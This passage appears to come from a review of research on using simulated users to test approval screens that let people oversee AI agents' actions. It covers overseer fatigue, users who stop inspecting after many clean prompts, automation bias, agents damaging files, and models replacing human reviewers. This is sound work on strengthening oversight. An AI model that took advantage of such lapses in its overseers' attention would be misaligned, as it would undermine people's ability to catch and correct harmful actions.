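| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Chance could explain the differences in success between countries, but not the difference between the two American dialects, which remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. That gap was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure is based on only 22 people. The researchers selected these groups by race as well as dialect, so they can't say how much of the gap comes from language. Whatever the cause, a tester who checked a simulator only on the first group would overestimate its accuracy for the others.

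Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than those with real ones. The researchers read 45 failed conversations from each group and decided who was responsible. With simulated customers, the agent alone was to blame in 48.9% of failures and the customer in 40.0%. With people, the agent was to blame in 24.5% and the customer in 62.2%. People misread their task or did only part of it. A better interface might prevent these failures, but a team relying on simulation would have seen fewer of them.

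### Ranking assistants

Simulated users have a better record at predicting which of several assistants people will prefer. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine language models as maths tutors or writing assistants and rated them from 1 to 10. They then had GPT-4o play the users and a language model rate the assistants in the simulated conversations.

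With a plain prompt, the simulated maths students wrote messages of about 90 words, while real ones averaged 16. The researchers therefore gave the simulator a profile of each person, including typical message length, how often the person asked for clarification and how they gave feedback. They compared ratings across 27 groups of conversations, divided by assistant and by difficulty or type of document. With the profiles, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings, where 1 means an identical order, rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, the tutoring result means that simulated and human ratings put about 79% of pairs of groups in the same order, up from 72%. A simulated tutoring session cost 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a real one.

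More detail in the profile did not always help. For tutoring, a description of how the person interacts worked best on its own. Adding descriptions of the person's knowledge and writing style made the simulator follow the interaction habits less well.

Results are likely to be weaker in practice for two reasons. First, the researchers extracted each profile from the conversation they were about to simulate, so it could include reactions to that particular assistant. A team testing a new design has no such conversation. Second, some of the ranking was easy, because people gave all the writing assistants similar ratings except for two small models, Phi-3 small and medium, which they rated lower. A simulator could achieve much of its correlation just by scoring those two lower.

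An independent test also supports this approach. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, replayed 351 real sessions in which people had worked with AI agents on web apps, games and other projects. Six simulated users took the people's places, and the researchers ranked nine agents by how satisfied each simulated user seemed. The method from Dou and colleagues came closest to the ranking based on real users, ordering 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly (a rank agreement of 0.67). The simulator whose behaviour best matched that of real users as a group ordered only 26 pairs correctly.

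### Twins who shop differently

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared individual people with simulated twins. Forty people each used Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to choose two products, such as a monitor for up to $400 or an outfit for a summer wedding. They had already answered a long survey about their background, personality and shopping habits. The researchers used the answers to create each person's twin with UXAgent and had the twins do the same shopping.

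On the surface, the twins behaved much like people. They sent 2.1 messages per session, compared with 1.9 for people, and most of their ratings of Rufus did not differ significantly from the human ones. Their decisions on whether to buy scored 0.9 out of 1 for agreement with people's decisions, but every person bought something, so a program that always bought would have scored 1.

A twin chose the same product as its human counterpart in only 1.3% of cases. Their sequences of actions had a similarity of just 0.11, on a scale where 1 is identical. Twins opened more of the recommended products and asked far more of the follow-up questions that Rufus suggested. Some difference is natural, since two people with the same background might also buy different monitors. Unlike the tests of COGENT, the study did not measure how much such people differ.

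The written comments matter more for design. One human participant was frustrated because Rufus "got my gender wrong" and kept offering men's clothes. Others disliked seeing fewer products at once than in an ordinary search. The twins rarely reported frustration and mostly praised Rufus as efficient and organised. A designer who read only the twins' comments would have found little to fix, even though the twins' average ratings were about right. Sun and colleagues recommend using such twins for early feedback alongside human participants.

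### Simulated users built from real sessions

Some newer methods build simulated users from recordings of people. *CUE*, which Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) describe in *CUEing User Simulators*, turns a recorded session into a list of numbers that represents how the person behaved. A second program turns those numbers into written instructions that any language model can use to play that person. CUE can also generate new lists of numbers to create users who don't resemble any particular recording. The researchers trained it on about 170,000 conversations.

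CUE, a method of giving a simulator a persona, was tested on 483 of the human conversations from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. It came closer than other such methods to the agent's success rate with real people and to the kinds of error the agent had made with them. It also made the simulated users more varied. Their score for covering the range of human behaviour rose from 0.64 to 0.83 with GPT-5.4 Mini and from 0.01 to 0.63 with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

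In one check, the researchers gave each simulated user the numbers from another person's session. A language model's rating of how closely the simulated user resembled the original person fell from 0.38 to 0.21. CUE must therefore capture something about the individual, although a score of 0.38 still indicates a loose resemblance.

To replay a particular person, CUE uses that person's whole conversation, including how it ended. Kantharuban and Mueller train it to ignore the task and the outcome but say they cannot guarantee that it does. If some information about the outcome still affects the replay, the replay will match the original conversation partly because CUE was given the ending, which is the problem *Controllable User Simulation* warns about. Sampling a new user avoids this problem, but the people in the training conversations may not resemble a company's customers.

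They also found that the methods that sounded most human did not necessarily reproduce the agent's successes and failures, so a team has to check both.

### Realism scores that miss the fault

Zhou and colleagues tested whether four existing sets of realism measures give a simulated user lower scores when it is faulty. They took a working simulated user and deliberately broke it in ten ways. One version approved broken work, one favoured a particular agent, one had the wrong goal, and others stopped early or revealed all their requirements at the start.

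The best two sets of measures detected six of the ten faults. The index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* detected none, perhaps because most of it counts words and phrases, and a user with the wrong goal can phrase things normally. None of the four sets detected the user that favoured one agent. The results were worst for approving broken work, the fault that matters most on an approval screen. One set's best measure almost always gave higher scores to groups of users told to approve broken work than to groups not told to.

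The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but this is less impressive because the researchers also designed the faults. The measures often failed when only some of the simulated users in a group were faulty. When half the users approved broken work, the group-level measures could not distinguish the group from one without faulty users.

Simulated users are easier to check on the approval screen than in an open-ended project, where it is hard to say what a good user should have objected to. On the approval screen, the team can plant violations and count how many the simulated user approves. The team still needs the same count from real users for comparison, because a simulated user that catches every violation is as unrealistic as one that approves them all.

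### Tuning a design on the simulator that tests it

Teams also use simulated users to improve a design, but this risks overfitting the design to the simulator's quirks. The simulated results then improve even if the design has become no better for real users.

To measure how serious this can be, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user each copy practised with. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person. Another, the learned user, was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Language models scored the practice conversations, and those scores served as the reward.

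Afterwards, 283 people used the assistants for writing tasks such as a blog post or personal statement. Each person saw two assistants' replies side by side for at least five turns and picked the better reply each turn.

| Practised with | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the learned user | Preferred by people over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (untrained) | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
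| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Learned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The scores run from 0 to 100 and are comparable only within a column. The assistant trained on the role-playing user gained 20 points when tested with that same simulated user. It showed no measurable gain with people, since the interval around its 50.6% result (46.5% to 54.9%) includes 50%. The assistant trained on the learned user did better with people than the untrained one (interval 54.3% to 61.8%), and people also preferred it to the assistant trained on the role-playing user 57.3% of the time.

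The two trained assistants scored equally well with the role-playing user but almost 10 points apart with the learned user. The gap was also almost 10 points with a second learned user, which was built from later conversations and which neither assistant had trained with. Testing on a simulator that was not used in tuning can therefore expose some overfitting, but not all of it. Even with the learned user, the assistant trained on role-play scored 12 points above the untrained one, an improvement that people did not notice. The language models that scored these conversations had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to produce responses that they score highly.

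Suh and colleagues tried to improve the role-playing user with real opening messages and a variety of personas, then compared the assistants on an automatic test made from real conversations. The improved role-play raised the win rate over the untrained assistant from 55.4% to 61.3%, still short of the 68.4% achieved with the learned user. Using a larger language model for the role-play made no significant difference, but a larger learned user raised the win rate to 75.0%. The study covers small assistants, and the test with people covers only writing, so these numbers would not apply to approvals.

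Choosing the best of many designs can cause overfitting even without any training. Suppose a team has 200 variants of the approval screen, and people would approve 20% of violating actions on each. The simulated user is right on average, but its error varies between variants with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of 200 such results will typically be about 2.7 standard deviations below the average, so the winning variant will show a simulated approval rate of about 6%. It appears to meet the 10% margin comfortably but is no safer than the rest. Running more simulated sessions will not reveal this, so the team needs a fresh test of the winner with people.

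Tuning an interface on simulated users can work for real ones. In *MARLUI*, Langerak, Christen and colleagues (2024) trained adaptive point-and-click interfaces without any human data. One program learned to carry out tasks on the interface while another learned to adapt the interface to help it. In tests with people, the interfaces performed about as well as ones adapted with methods that learned from human data. The tasks had clear goals and few possible actions, so the simulated user had less room to differ from a person than it would in an open conversation. The approval screen has just as few possible actions, but how much the user cares about catching a violation is unknown, and a design could easily overfit to a simulated user who cares too much.

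### Warning signs

A tester can look for most of these problems in the logs or with a few extra runs:

- Repeated runs of the same prompt almost always end the same way. People disagree about whether to approve an action, so a simulated approval rate of 0% or 100% on nearly every prompt suggests that the model is solving the task and not imitating a user.
- The first message contains everything the assistant will need, or the user restates an instruction just before it becomes relevant.
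- The user accepts work that isn't there. In one replay by Zhou and colleagues, the user had asked for a logo and banner. One agent delivered the images and another supplied only text to paste into an image generator, and the simulated user called both results "perfect". A tester can remove part of a result and see whether the user objects.
- The user does the assistant's job. One of their simulated users put code in its messages about three and a half times as often as real users did, and some of that code fixed the agent's mistakes.
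- Nobody gets annoyed, gives up or misreads the screen, and the assistant is to blame for nearly every failure.
- A realism score goes up after a change that should have made the user worse. When Zhou and colleagues cut sessions short, some of their own scores improved, because their simulated users normally went on longer than people.
- The conclusion changes when a different model plays the user, or when the provider updates the model.
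- The design has improved a great deal with the simulator used to tune it and much less with any other.
- The simulated average matches the human one, but nobody has compared the two separately for violations and harmless actions, for easy and hard tasks, or for different groups of users.

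## Using a simulated overseer in place of a human one

A model can take the overseer's place at an approval screen in two ways. Before release, a team can run a simulated overseer on the screen to predict which violations people will approve. After release, a company can let a language model approve or reject the assistant's actions, so that no person sees most of them. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces the approval prompt with an automated check, is a step towards the second use.

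Predicting a reviewer's decisions and doing the reviewer's job well call for opposite qualities, so a model that predicts those decisions accurately is not necessarily a good replacement for the reviewer.

### Predicting the reviewer and replacing the reviewer

A simulated overseer that predicts people accurately has to miss the violations they miss. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved 55% of unsafe actions on the short prompt, so an accurate model of them would also approve about 55%, which would make it unsuitable for protecting real files. A model that protected files well would catch every violation, so every screen a team tested with it would look safe.

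Current language models can be stricter overseers than people. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five of them audit another model's work on 19 compliance tasks, with the evidence against a wrong answer always in view. The auditors caught nearly all the errors, but some rejected more correct work when the account of the work was more elaborate. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers mostly erred by approving too much. A team that tested its screen with such an auditor would expect few unsafe approvals and too many rejections, but customers would probably approve too much unsafe work and reject little.

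A model that matches the human approval rate may still reach its decisions differently than people do. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), language models moved towards a partner's choices about as much as people did, but showed little of the mutual adjustment found in human pairs. How responsible the models said they felt had little to do with what they did. A simulated overseer's explanation of why it approved something is therefore weak evidence about how it decides, and even weaker evidence about how a person would.

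Replacing the human overseer also removes a person's authorisation, which catch rates don't measure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces the "human in the loop" partly to aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm, and partly to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions. A model might well take over the job of preventing harm. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly distinguishes permission, which means blocking disallowed actions, from authority, which means the right person exercises informed judgement before the action happens.

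In the invoice scenario, a model could notice that the raw rows go beyond the accountant's instruction. But only the accountant, or someone else with the authority, can decide that the auditor may see them after all. If the file goes out wrongly, the accountant can also answer for approving it. With a model in that role, responsibility shifts to whoever chose the model, who never saw the file. (For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act expects a person to be able to step in.)

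One objection is that someone who clicks through forty prompts has authority in name only. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) agrees that a final approval step does not by itself make a person meaningfully responsible. An automated check may therefore be the better safeguard in some cases. The case for using one has to rest on the violations it misses and the harmless actions it blocks, and on a decision about who answers for its mistakes. Predictions of how people use the screen don't provide that evidence or settle who is responsible.

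### When a rational user stops checking

A simulated overseer for testing a screen needs a rule for when to look closely. In the simplest version, the user either accepts a prompt at once or inspects it first. A rational user inspects when:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the user's estimate of the chance that the action is a violation, d is the chance that an inspection finds the violation, L is the time lost if the user approves it, and c is the time an inspection takes. Suppose an inspection takes 40 seconds, roughly the time needed to open and read 150 words of details, and finds 70% of violations. Suppose also that the user loses an hour, or 3,600 seconds, by approving a violation. Inspecting is then worthwhile if p is above 40 / (0.7 × 3,600), or 1 in 63.

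The user's estimate changes with experience. A Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), is a convenient way to represent it, and its average is a / (a + b). A new user with the belief Beta(1, 9) expects one action in ten to be a violation. Each action that seems faultless adds 1 to b, so after n of them the estimate is 1 / (10 + n). After 53 actions it reaches the threshold of 1 in 63, and the user stops checking. If L doubles, the threshold falls to 1 in 126 and the user keeps checking until action 116.

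This user treats a clean inspection as proof that the action was harmless. A user who allowed for the 30% of violations that inspections miss would keep checking for about 77 actions.

The user may stop inspecting even though the assistant still needs watching. Suppose one action in fifty is really a violation. An inspection is then worth 50 seconds on average and takes 40, so the user should continue. But each inspection has only a 1.4% chance of finding a violation, so 47% of users will find none in their first 53 inspections (0.986^53 is 0.47) and will stop.

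From then on, when the user approves a violation, they see nothing wrong and count it as another faultless action, so silent faults don't correct the mistake. By action 1,000 the estimate is 1 in 1,010, although the assistant has proposed about 20 violations. Only a failure that the user notices will raise the estimate. If one appeared at action 54, the estimate would jump to 1 in 32 and the user would go back to checking for another 62 actions.

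The model also implies that a better assistant can result in more violations getting through. A user who knows the true violation rate inspects every action when one in fifty is a violation, and the violations that get through make up 0.6% of all actions. If the rate improves to one in seventy, inspecting is no longer worthwhile, so the user stops and all the violations get through, which is 1.4% of actions.

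That jump comes from treating inspection as all or nothing. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, lets a worker choose how many minutes to spend checking an AI's draft. As the AI improves, the worker checks for less time, and the share of drafts that go out with an error stays the same until checking is no longer worthwhile. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average and missing one wastes ten hours. A worker who thinks the AI is ten times as reliable as it is saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but loses 33 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Underestimating its reliability by the same factor loses only 7 minutes, so a team that can't get users' trust exactly right loses less time if users trust the AI too little.

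Lijo tested part of this on a language model that could look up any of nine figures in a draft. The model nearly always checked all nine or none. In the experiment, 30% of drafts contained an error. When the model was told that only 3% did, it checked about seven fewer figures than when told the truth, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts instead of none. The prompt stated the cost of a check and of a missed error, so the result may show only that the model can calculate whether checking is worth the cost. Lijo writes that the experiment "says nothing directly about people".

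For a real user, nobody has measured the quantities in the check-or-accept model, and the forecast is very sensitive to them:

| Assumption | Faultless actions before the user stops checking |
|---|---|
| As above | 53 |
| Loss doubled to two hours | 116 |
| Inspection takes 20 seconds | 116 |
| Inspection finds 35% of violations | 22 |
| User expects one violation in fifty at the start: Beta(1, 49) | 13 |
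| User expects one in ten, but holds the belief more firmly: Beta(10, 90) | 530 |

The users in the first and last rows start from the same 10% estimate and differ only in how much evidence it takes to change their minds. A questionnaire asking new users how often they expect a violation would not reveal this difference.

L is also the loss as the user sees it, which may be much smaller than the company's. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that when the consequences of a missed fault feel remote, it is rational for programmers to skim an agent's changes, even if they mean to be careful. It also describes research in which people checked more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of errors seemed worse. This research is some evidence for the direction of the model's predictions, but there is none for the figure of 53.

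Related models make other simplifications. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) calculates when a person should confirm the steps of an agent's task, with time as the only quantity to minimise. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) uses the same cycle of belief, choice and updated belief, but its simulated people can also do the task themselves.

### What people did with a coding agent

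Dissanayake and colleagues began by interviewing 12 regular users of AI. Several described something close to the check-or-accept rule. They checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time or when the AI had been doing well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. The model represents checking as a deliberate choice, but other users had stopped checking without deciding to. They noticed only when something went wrong, as when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

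In the experiment that followed, 36 people who knew some Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. For two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. For another two, it wrote code that passed the supplied checks but had a silent fault. For the other two, the checks failed visibly, and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

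Dissanayake and colleagues had usable results for 71 of the silent-fault tasks, and participants fixed the fault in 28 of them (39%). They fixed 10 of 36 in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first solutions performed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers 57%, but those groups had only six and seven people.

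People seldom failed because they did nothing:

| Stage reached | Silent-fault tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the supplied checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults by other routes. In 23 tasks they checked only in a generic way, for instance by rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, the evidence was on the screen and they misread it. Lijo's language model corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so all its misses came from not looking. A simulated overseer built on such a model would not reproduce the human failure of misreading evidence on the screen.

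The figures also cast doubt on using a single value for d. People fixed the fault in 28 (43%) of the 65 tasks where they did some checking of their own. With d at 0.43, the user in the check-or-accept model stops after 29 actions instead of 53. The success rate also ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. At 8%, a user who expected one violation in ten would never inspect.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. When a silent fault came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It is still hard to explain with the check-or-accept model, in which one success after a failure lowers the estimated error rate only from 2 in 64 to 2 in 65. If the pattern holds up, alertness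 after a failure is not a slowly changing belief about the error rate.

The tasks were short, the faults were planted and at least one participant said the stakes felt low. People might check more carefully when their own work is at risk, but they might check less when the agent has changed thousands of lines.

### Approving out of habit

One reason people approve bad actions is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Approval fatigue is narrower and occurs when users have answered so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. On the approval screen, a user affected by either one can look exactly like the rational user who has passed the 53rd action.

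Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review when a deadline was close. The study concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. The team cannot use a log of approvals to tell which explanation applies, just as it could not use one to tell Ann's beliefs from Ben's. It needs to know because the remedies differ. Telling users the true violation rate might lead someone who had underestimated it to start reviewing carefully again, but would do little for someone tired of prompts.

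Some users stop deciding whether to accept or inspect each action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on a mode that approves everything, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. These are reports of damage, so they don't show how common either problem is. A simulated overseer that can only approve, reject or inspect would miss the decision to approve everything in advance, which contributed to most of the 105 cases.

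Beliefs about the assistant also can't easily explain a pattern in Yan's data. People who decided on each action separately approved about 40% of the overreaching actions they saw in prompts, while those who had first written standing rules approved 66.8%. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison doesn't prove that the rules caused the difference, because the people who wrote rules saw only the actions their own rules sent them.

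An overseer's ability can change over months, as can their attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reviews evidence that people who hand work to automation get less practice in the skills they need to judge its work. In the check-or-accept model, this would lower d, which makes inspection less worthwhile, so the user practises even less. A simulated overseer fitted to a one-hour session would not show this decline.

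### Warnings can lower trust without improving judgement

If people approve too much, a designer can try to make them more suspicious. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of doing so with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. For the logic questions, the researchers made the advice right half the time.

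One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw reasoning that supported an answer without stating it. The table covers the logic questions where a person's first answer differed from the advice:

| Version | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
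| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and unstated answers made people follow wrong advice less often. People also seemed to follow right advice less often, though that drop could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio between the two columns, from 1.17 to 1.62, and nothing significantly improved it for the jars. The reminder's success could easily be luck, because it was one of several comparisons and had a p-value of 0.04. Bo and colleagues also expect people to start ignoring a permanent reminder.

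The same ratio applies to approvals. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people approved harmless actions 1.7 times as often as unsafe ones on the short prompt, and 3.5 times as often on the consequence screen. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but information that helps people tell good from bad looks more promising than a general warning. A team has to measure approvals of both harmless and unsafe actions, because a screen that merely makes people reject more will also reduce unsafe approvals.

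On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they had been wrong to follow or ignore the advice than when they had been right. This result, together with the confident programmers who missed silent faults, is a good reason not to judge oversight by asking users how sure they are.

Participants in the trial received advice after working out their own answer, but few people decide what an assistant should do before they read its prompt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about suggestions carry over to actions an agent takes by itself.

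### Modelling trust

The check-or-accept model treats trust as an estimate of the error rate. Other researchers have people report their trust and fit equations to the answers. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, asked 51 people to supervise a simulated team of robots searching for survivors. Participants reported each rise or fall in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points. In simplified form, the model predicts trust T at the next moment as:

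T(next) = A × T(now) + B × P + G

P measures the robots' recent success in finding survivors against their longer-term record. A sets how much of the present trust carries over, B sets how strongly trust responds to performance, and G is a constant. The model is switched linear, meaning it uses one set of A, B and G when P is negative and another otherwise, so trust can fall faster than it grows.

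The participants fell into three groups. About 59% adjusted their trust at similar rates after good and bad performance, 33% lost it quickly and regained it slowly, and 8% did the opposite. Williams and colleagues fitted the model to each person's first session and tested it on the second. For the two smaller groups, the group's equation had a lower maximum error than the individual equations, which had been fitted to details of the first session that did not recur. This result is encouraging for teams that can't collect much data on each user.

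The fitted value of B doesn't make sense for the group that lost trust quickly, though. It is negative, so better performance slightly lowers the predicted trust. Something other than performance may have influenced the trust these people reported.

The trust reports are real measurements of what people said. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Someone who distrusts the assistant may still approve its action to save time. A trust model can therefore predict approvals only if the link between trust and reliance has been measured.

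Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured how doctors' trust in a simulated AI related to whether they accepted its diagnoses. Each doctor diagnosed 30 patients from descriptions, seeing the AI's diagnosis after making their own and then having the chance to change their mind. After every case, they learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

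These doctors could adjust their trust after every mistake because somebody told them about it. A user who approves a silent fault isn't told, so the trust equations would have to use apparent performance, which stays perfect.

In a separate experiment with science questions, Srinivasan and Thomason used people's trust ratings to decide when to impose a ten-second pause before the final decision. Imposing the pause only when trust was high reduced overreliance. An approval screen could do the same if it had a measure of the user's trust in the assistant. But the researchers could not accurately predict high or low trust from people's interactions alone, so users might have to keep rating their trust.

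### Measured fatigue and assumed fatigue

Several systems decide when to refer a case to a person by predicting how tired the person is. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, describe one called FALCON. Its simulated expert improves over the first few cases and then tires along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + exp(k × (cases handled − midpoint)))

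In one example curve, the simulated expert's accuracy peaks at 100% and falls towards a base of 70%. In a session of 100 cases, this expert is about 85% accurate after 38 cases and 73% accurate after 60. Only cases sent to the expert count towards fatigue, and each new session starts with a rested expert.

On four sets of images, FALCON beat methods that assume an expert's accuracy stays constant. The experts in these tests were simulated. Zhang and colleagues chose ranges for the peak, base and steepness of the accuracy curve, drew each expert's values from them at random, and generated the expert's answers from the resulting curve. They took the curve's general shape from psychological research on fatigue. The experiments show that FALCON can adapt to a decline of this shape, but they don't test whether a human reviewer's accuracy declines this way.

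The curve would also need to change for approvals. When FALCON's expert makes an error, every wrong label is equally likely. A tired person at an approval screen probably errs by approving, so their accuracy on harmless actions might even rise while they let more violations through.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates an approval gate with a reviewer who tires, and finds that asking about more actions can be less safe. Suppose that asking about only the riskiest fifth of actions shows the user 80% of violations, and the user catches 60% of those. The screen then stops 48% of all violations. Asking about every action shows the user every violation, but stops fewer of them if the extra prompts push the catch rate below 48%. The reasoning is sound, and it supports Microsoft's argument, described in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), that only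 higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Whether it applies to a particular screen depends on how steeply real users' catch rate falls as prompts increase, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* states that its results come from modelling, not from studies of people.

Anthropic found that its testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. FALCON's most exhausted simulated pathologists level off at 60% to 70%, far above even the testers' starting rate, so using FALCON's curve would make the approval screen look much safer than it is.

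The measurement doesn't show why people's performance declined. Fatigue would produce the drop, but so would growing trust in the assistant. In the check-or-accept model, users' expectation of a violation falls below the threshold for checking after about the same number of prompts, even without fatigue. A team could separate the two explanations by planting violations among the first prompts after a night's rest. If users catch more of them than they did the previous evening, fatigue was at least part of the cause, and shorter sessions may help. If they catch just as few, rest doesn't help, and a simulated overseer whose vigilance resets each morning will stop more violations than people do.

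## Combining simulated runs with a human sample

A simulated user that differs from people can still help to test an interface, provided the team measures the difference on a sample of people and corrects for it. This method, statistical calibration, leaves the simulator as it is and adjusts its results. (The "calibration" in the FDA's guidance means tuning the model itself.)

### Exploring with simulated users, confirming with people

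*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how behavioural scientists use language models as participants. Many researchers check that a model reproduces some known human results, then treat simulated and human participants as interchangeable in related studies. Hullman and colleagues think this approach suits exploration, such as finding a confusing instruction or choosing which of many designs to test on people. They argue that researchers need statistical calibration to confirm a claim about people, because a model that matched human results in past studies could still be systematically wrong in the next one.

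Simulated runs can show effects that people don't. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, had three language models repeat 156 experiments from psychology and management. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects. But where the original study found no significant effect, the models produced one 68% to 83% of the time. Their effects were also about two to three times as large as the human ones. This may be partly because the models' data is less noisy, in which case some of the extra effects could be real ones that the human studies missed.

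Suppose a team tries 100 changes to the approval screen, 10 of which would reduce unsafe approvals. If a simulated test detected 77% of the real improvements but also reported an improvement for 75% of the useless changes, it would flag about 8 real improvements and 68 useless changes. Only about one in ten flagged changes would be a real improvement, no better than picking at random. Ranking the changes by the size of the simulated effect may work better, though Hullman and colleagues warn that such rankings are coarser than they look.

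High agreement on individual decisions doesn't guarantee an accurate comparison between designs if the errors depend on the design. Suppose a simulated user agrees with people on every decision for one design and on 80% of decisions for the other. Overall agreement is 90%, but if the disagreements all go the same way, the simulated difference between the designs is wrong by 20 percentage points.

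### The calibrated estimate

The calculation needs two sets of trials. In a small set of n trials, people decide whether to approve violating actions, and the simulated user decides on the same actions under the same conditions. In a much larger set of N trials, only the simulated user decides. Let Y be 1 if the person approves the violation and 0 if not, and let f be the simulated user's decision, coded the same way. The human approval rate splits into two parts:

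average Y = average f + average (Y − f)

The large set estimates the first part and the small set estimates the second:

calibrated rate = (mean of f over the N trials) + (mean of Y − f over the n trials)

Suppose the simulated user approves 20% of violations in the large set. In 200 human trials, people approve 30% and the simulated user approves 18%. Adding the 12-point difference to 20% gives a calibrated rate of 32%. Any bias in the simulated user affects both of its approval rates equally, on average, and cancels out. The method was recently named prediction-powered inference, but Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s.

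The correction removes bias but brings in noise from the simulated user's own decisions. A weight λ controls how much the simulator counts:

calibrated rate = (mean of Y) + λ × (mean of f over the N trials − mean of f over the n trials)

With λ = 1 this is the earlier formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulator. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give its variance, which with unlimited simulation comes to:

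(σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²) / n

Here σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the human and simulated outcomes, and ρ is the correlation between them across trials. The variance is smallest when λ = ρσ_Y/σ_f, where it becomes:

σ_Y² (1 − ρ²) / n

The calibrated estimate is then as precise as n / (1 − ρ²) human trials would be alone. If people approve 30% of violations, σ_Y² is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and 200 human trials have a standard error of √(0.21/200), or 3.2 points. A correlation of 0.5 reduces this to 2.8 points, equal to about 267 human trials:

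| Correlation between human and simulated decisions | Standard error | Equivalent number of human trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 points | 200 |
| 0.35 | 3.0 points | 228 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 points | 267 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 points | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 points | 1,053 |

If the correlation were 0.3 and the team left the weight λ at 1, the standard error in this example would be 3.6 points, which is larger than it would be using the human sample alone.

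Even a correlation of 0.5 is hard to reach. With these approval rates, people would have to approve about 76% of the violations that the simulated user approves and only 19% of those it rejects. Measured gains have been smaller than a correlation of 0.5 would give. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%, which implies a correlation of about 0.35. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) estimated 83 outcomes from US surveys. Models trained on survey answers produced gains of 7% to 12%, and language models produced smaller ones.

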